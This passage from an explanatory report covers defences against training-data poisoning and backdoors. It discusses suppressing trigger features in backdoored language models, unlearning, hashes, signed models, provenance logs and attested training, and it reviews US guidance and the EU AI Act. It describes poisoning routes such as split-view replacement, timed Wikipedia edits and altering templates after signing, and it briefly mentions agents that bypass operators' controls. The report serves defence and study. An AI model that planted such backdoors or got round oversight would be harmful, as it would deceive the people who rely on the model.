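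A defender can also try to disable the parts of a network that carry out the planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied this in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers decomposed the models' activations into separate features and could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing certain features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, could stop the switch. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so a defender who disables only the best detectors may leave the behaviour intact.

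### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. Many methods do this approximately, for instance by training the model to do worse on those examples while preserving its performance on the rest. The defender must first identify the poisoned examples, and missing any of them can leave the backdoor in place.

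Even a complete list of the poisoned examples may not be enough to repair a model. In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several approximate unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget. These included methods that had worked in other unlearning tests, so success at forgetting ordinary data is weak evidence that a method can remove a backdoor.

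Training separate models on separate parts of the data makes exact unlearning possible. If the payments company used the 250-model voting system and found ten poisoned payments, it could delete them and retrain at most ten models. The result would be the same as if those payments had never been in the table. With 500 poisoned payments scattered at random, it would have to retrain about 216 models, which would save little work compared with retraining all 250.

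## Which practices protect training data, and what does each one prove?

A company can delete poisoned examples and retrain only if it knows which examples are poisoned and which models were trained on them. It can rarely work this out after an attack unless it was already keeping records. The NSA (2025) and its partner agencies recommend such records in *AI Data Security*, their joint guidance for organisations that use AI. They list ten practices but don't rank them or report how much any of them reduces poisoning. The table groups the ten by purpose.

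| Purpose | Practices | Value against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing or revealing changes | Reliable sources and provenance records, hashes, digital signatures, trusted computing environments, data classification with access control | Direct |
| Keeping data secret | Encryption, certified storage devices, privacy-preserving techniques, secure deletion | Mostly indirect |
| Keeping protection current | Regular risk assessments | Depends on what the assessors look for |

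Keeping data secret protects it better against theft than against poisoning. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but an intruder who logs in as a data scientist can read and edit the decrypted table. Federated learning, a privacy technique in which several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data, may even help a poisoner because nobody can inspect the whole training set.

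### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one label from "fraud" to "legitimate" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given code. Trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷.

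The hash function is public, however, so an intruder who changes a file can also calculate its new hash. The check is useful only if he can't replace the stored hash as well. A digital signature solves this problem. The company lists the hashes of all its files and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a file means its hash no longer matches the list, and changing the list makes the signature invalid. *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating machine-learning files, explains that software signing also hashes the content and signs only the hash.

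The NSA recommends that organisations digitally sign their original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. It also recommends signature methods designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact version of the data. It doesn't prove that this person checked the data, was honest, or was the key's rightful owner.

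Provenance records need protection too. The agencies recommend an append-only log, to which people can add entries but whose existing entries they can't alter. One common design links each entry to the one before:

h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ entry n)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Altering entry 40 changes h(40) and every later code. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes in seconds, so another party has to hold a copy of the latest one. The payments company might send it to its auditor every night. Without an outside copy, a single party could change data undetected, which the agencies aim to prevent.

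The agencies acknowledge that an append-only log can conflict with the need to delete data. A company can delete a customer's record and keep its hash in the log, which still proves that the record existed and when it was removed. But investigators can no longer search that record for a trigger.

Access control can prevent tampering, which hashes, signatures and logs only reveal. At the payments company, the training program needs to read the table but not write to it, and a labelling contractor needs to change labels but not amounts. The agencies classify data by sensitivity and tie access to that classification. If a company judges sensitivity only by secrecy, it could leave its copy of a public dataset poorly protected, and someone could alter that copy to poison a model.

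### One dataset from download to training

Suppose the payments company buys 2 million labelled payments from another processor, in 200 files, and adds them to the training table for its July model. It could protect them in six steps:

1. **Check the delivery.** The supplier provides a signed list of hashes. The company hashes the 200 files it has downloaded and compares the results. If they match, nobody has changed the files since the supplier made the list.
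2. **Record what arrived.** The company looks for anomalies, signs its own list of hashes and adds it to the log. This fixes the contents of the files at that moment. If the supplier provided no hashes, the company's protection begins here.
3. **Log every change.** An engineer converts dollar amounts to euros. The company keeps the originals and stores the converted files as new entries, with the conversion program and the engineer's signature. The log shows whose key approved the change. If the program always gives the same output, an auditor can rerun it on the originals and prove that the engineer changed nothing else.
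4. **Check before training.** The training program verifies the signature and recalculates the hash of every file it loads. A match proves that it is about to use the approved version.
5. **Stop on a mismatch.** The NSA advises aborting the training run and auditing the database. A mismatch proves that a file differs from its record, but the cause could be an attacker, a damaged disk or an engineer who forgot to log a correction.
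6. **Link the data to the model.** The company stores the signed list's hash with the finished model. This records which data the model used, although a reader still has to trust the program that wrote the record.

The hash check in step 4 is useful against small attacks because it is equally sensitive to changes of any size. An intruder who relabels 500 of 10 million payments barely moves the statistics that the company monitors. But if he edits the stored file directly, its hash won't match, even if he changes only one label.

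The attacker can get around the check by submitting the edit as an official revision. If the stolen login is enough to sign revisions, the altered file becomes the approved version, and the log lists the data scientist as the author of the change. The company can make this harder by keeping signing keys on separate devices and requiring a second person to approve changes to old labels.

The company should hash the data as it loads, because an intruder could alter a file between an earlier check and the start of training. Hashing the payments table would be quick. At a kilobyte per payment, the table is 10 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can check it in ten seconds. At the same speed, 300 terabytes of pictures would take about three and a half days on one machine, but less than an hour on 100 machines.

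None of the six steps stops a criminal who makes 300 small purchases with stolen cards and his own delivery code, because the payments happened and the company recorded them accurately. A valid hash shows that data has not changed since someone recorded it, but the data could already have been harmful at that point.

### Downloaded pictures and crawled pages

Hashes are a good defence against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker replaces pictures after a dataset's publisher has listed their addresses. If the publisher recorded each picture's hash, a developer who downloads a replacement will get a different hash and can discard the picture. The NSA also wants publishers to download their data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. Hashes fail if the attacker already controlled the website when the publisher made the list, because the publisher will have recorded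 the malicious picture's hash.

Hash checks also reject pictures that a website has only resized, because an ordinary hash can't show whether a change was small or large. Perceptual hashes give similar codes to pictures that look alike, so a check using them would accept a resized picture. It might also accept a picture that a clean-label attack has altered in ways viewers barely notice.

With a fresh web crawl, developers have no trusted earlier version to compare against. Many pages are new, and others have changed for good reasons, as a newspaper's front page does every day. Developers can hash each page when it arrives to detect later tampering with their copy, but a page that was already poisoned will also get a valid hash. The agencies advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. Developers of large language models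 are unlikely to follow this advice, since much of their pretraining text comes from web crawls.

For media files, the NSA also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. These can show that a photograph came from a particular news agency, but not that the caption is true. An attacker can attach valid credentials to his own pictures, so developers still have to decide which signers to trust.

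### Random snapshots, agreement among sources and certificates

Frontrunning works because an attacker can predict when Wikipedia will copy an article. The agencies recommend copying articles in random order or holding edits back for review before a snapshot's release. If copying takes 24 hours in random order, an edit made during that time that volunteers undo after five minutes has at most a 0.35% chance (5 ÷ 1,440) of being copied. If the edit lasts an hour, the chance is at most about 4%. But an edit made just before copying starts is certain to be copied if nobody notices it for a day.

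Random order therefore protects popular articles much better than obscure ones. Holding edits for review can protect both, but only if the reviewers recognise the malicious ones. The agencies concede that a malicious edit is difficult to recognise when it looks valid to people but affects what a model learns.

One suggested defense for web crawls is to rely on agreement among sources. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which forces an attacker to control many sites. However, websites are cheap, and one owner can run hundreds of them. The pro-Russian Pravda network, for example, publishes the same claims on a large group of sites, so a developer who counted its addresses would mistake one source for many. The developer would need to count independent owners instead, which is much harder.

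Requiring sources to agree also removes accurate material that appears only once, such as a local newspaper's report. It can conflict with the agencies' advice to delete duplicates, because deleting them first destroys the evidence of agreement, so a developer should count the copies before deleting any. The payments company can't use this method for single transactions, because its own records may be the only source.

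The agencies also suggest that buyers ask for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier who hasn't found the poison in a dataset can truthfully sign such a certificate. The agencies describe filtering web-scale data as "a best-effort endeavor" for which they can't yet prescribe exact methods. A certificate is more useful if the supplier describes the filters and provides test results, as the guidance recommends. Although it isn't a technical check of the data, it may also help the buyer hold the supplier responsible later.

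### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

If only a few examples are poisoned, the NSA's guidance suggests adding harmless ones until they "outnumber" the poisoned ones and the model "forgets" them. This remedy now looks doubtful because Souly and colleagues found five months later that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models trained on very different amounts of clean text.

More clean data can still help. If an attacker mislabels a few fraudulent payments that resemble thousands of others, the model will learn the right answer from additional, correctly labelled fraud. More clean data won't help much against a rare trigger such as the criminal's delivery code, which ordinary payments don't contain. Correctly labelled fraudulent payments containing the code would help, but the company would have to know the code to create them.

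The guidance suggests data augmentation as one way to get more examples, by making slightly altered copies of existing ones, such as cropped or mirrored pictures. A developer who augments a dataset without knowing which examples are poisoned copies those too. Making five variations of every payment would turn 200 poisoned payments into 1,200 without changing their share of the data. The attack could become stronger if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Augmentation helps if it destroys the trigger, for instance by cropping a patch out of a picture, but it may leave a delivery code unchanged.

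The finding about fixed numbers may not apply to every attack, because Hu and colleagues' results for a command-running backdoor don't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. Developers should therefore not rely on extra clean data to remove a backdoor, though they may have other good reasons to collect it.

### Finding affected models and going back

Lineage records show which data and earlier models went into each model. Suppose the supplier of the 2 million payments announces on 20 September that an intruder had tampered with file 17 before the sale. The signed hashes matched because the supplier made them after the tampering. The payments company searches its records for that file's hash and finds it in the training tables for July, August and September. Three versions of the fraud classifier are affected, and the September one is in service.

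The records should also include models that learned from other models. If the company used the July classifier's scores to train a program that sets spending limits, the poisoned data may have affected that program even if file 17 was not in its training data. The NSA therefore advises organisations to track training data from one model to the next.

The company can quickly restore the June classifier, since it predates the purchase. This is only a stopgap, because that classifier was not trained on the past three months of fraud. For a lasting repair, the company has to remove the 10,000 payments in file 17 and any data derived from them, then retrain. If it restores the June classifier but leaves those payments in the table, the October model will be poisoned too.

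A hash can show that a file differs from an earlier version, but investigators need the earlier version itself to see which labels changed and to restore them. At 10 gigabytes a month, the payments company can easily keep a year of complete tables. Developers with hundreds of terabytes may have to store only the changes between versions.

According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, version-control systems let teams return to an earlier version when performance deteriorates. A backdoor may never make performance worse, so the team needs some other reason to go back. It also has to know when the attack began, or it may restore a version that was already poisoned.

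Records are often less complete for public models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and cites an earlier study which found that developers often leave dependencies between models implicit and track them poorly. If a popular model were poisoned, a search of declared dependencies would miss any models built from it whose developers had never named it.

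### Signed models

Organisations have begun to sign finished models. OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies one signature to the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. Developers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a free signing system. As *Sentry* explains, Sigstore checks the signer's identity through an existing login and records the signature in a public log.

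When signatures are tied to a login, developers don't have to protect a long-lived key. But an intruder who steals an account may be able to create signatures in the owner's name. The public log records these signatures, but the owner will notice them only if someone monitors the log for unexpected ones.

The AI chipmaker NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to a July 2025 company post that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites. Checking signatures is less advanced. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up verification by hand when they download models for use. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running services on many machines, can check signatures before a model starts, but only for services that operators have marked for checking. The software company Red Hat distributes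 a version of the add-on.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model. Developers often change these after signing the parameters, which changes the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature. Signing the entire package and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but developers rarely do this on open model hubs.

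Another gap arises when a developer quantises a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* deals with this gap between the signed model and the one a company runs. The original signature can't validate the new files, so someone has to sign them again, preferably with a record of how they were made from the original model.

Even a complete signature on a model proves nothing about its training data. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text and then signs the result, customers receive an authentic copy of a backdoored model. To verify what the model was trained on, they would also need signed data and a reliable record connecting that data to the model.

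### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Software companies use these lists to find which programs contain a faulty library, and an AI bill of materials extends the idea to models and datasets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends including dataset references, descriptions of how the data was processed, and cryptographic links to both. The list omits the raw data because it may be confidential. The paper argues that such a list would help investigators trace data through repeated retraining.

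*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes several bill-of-materials formats that researchers designed specifically for AI, none of which is formally standardised. CycloneDX, a general format that can also describe models and datasets, is an international standard (ECMA-424).

A bill of materials can follow a standard format and still omit datasets, because a program that generates it from a model's public page can list only the datasets that the developer named there. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examined 97,940 bills of materials generated from Hugging Face's public model pages. It cites a smaller study of 312 models that found incomplete metadata and inconsistent model descriptions.

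If a model's bill of materials lists "payments-2026-06" as training data and includes the dataset's hash, an auditor can confirm that a file he receives is the one listed. He still can't tell whether the developer trained on that file, or whether they also used others.

### Attested training

Trusted hardware can provide some of that missing evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter in normal use. When a program starts there, the hardware calculates the program's hash and signs it with a key built into the chip. Through a process called remote attestation, an outsider can check this signature to confirm that the expected program is running on a genuine device.

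*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how signing keys built into hardware could be used to document a training run. Keys in the processor and the graphics chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start, along with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. If the program also signs the finished model, an auditor can connect a particular dataset to a particular model without relying on the developer's word.

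*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a developer could use this method to prove that a training run didn't include a prohibited dataset, without revealing the data. The proof would cover known files but not unknown poison. It would cover only the attested run, and a developer could still use other machines that keep no such records.

Reports differ on whether training models inside trusted environments is practical. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording the history of models, cites a system that fine-tunes language models such as Llama 2 inside trusted environments with less than 10% overhead. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) finds that training a large model entirely inside a trusted environment is often impractical. The difference may be due to the hardware and the task. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* assumes older machines whose trusted environment covers only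 the CPU, whereas most large-scale training runs on GPUs. *PAL*M* (2026), which covers attesting the properties of large generative models, notes that some newer GPUs have their own trusted environments.

For older machines, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* proposes leaving the heavy calculations to an untrusted graphics chip and repeating a random selection of them in the trusted area. If a cheat falsifies a share *f* of the steps and the checker independently repeats *k* steps chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is

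1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If an attacker falsified 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would catch him about 95% of the time, but only about 3% of the time if he falsified one step in 10,000. Random checks therefore work best against an attacker who has to interfere often.

Trusted environments also have weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and that owners have to replace the hardware if someone breaks a cryptographic method built into it. Standards for attesting a model's whole life, from training data to output, are at an early stage. Sharif has proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is still a draft.

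### What US standards recommend

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks has been final since March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition, naming Maia Hamin as its author. The draft writes "SI systems" where the earlier edition had "AI systems". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order now directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. NIST intends the taxonomy as a common language for other standards and practice guides, so it imposes no duties on companies.

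NIST is also adapting its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations should keep inventories of their models and datasets and verify the origin and integrity of training data as rigorously as they do for software and hardware. NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. Its page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and gives no final version.

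NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have since issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices cover agents that bypass their operators' controls, so they are of limited use to a company that finds altered labels in its training table.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The legal duties in the European Union's AI Act that are most relevant to poisoning apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, and they haven't taken effect yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that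 the new schedule covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 10, 12 and 15.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to have suitable procedures for matters such as the origin, labelling and cleaning of training, validation and test data, which must be as free of errors as possible. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, keeps these criteria and moves the rules on using sensitive personal data to correct bias into a new Article 4a. Developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, so they can't keep a full copy of the original dataset for later investigations. Article 10 doesn't prescribe hashes or signatures, though both would help a developer show where data came from and that nobody had changed it since.

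Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs cover the system in use, so they might help an investigator find suspicious decisions, but they don't record who changed a label before training. A developer would need a separate log of changes to the data to trace that.

Article 15 is the only one of the three that mentions poisoning. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. The Act's term for tampering with those components is "model poisoning". Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The article sets no maximum attack success rate and requires no particular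 defence, so developers and regulators will have to decide what is appropriate for each system.

Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. That clause doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change, which matters for any model updated monthly. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The payments company's classifier would probably fall outside all of these duties, because Annex III's entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.
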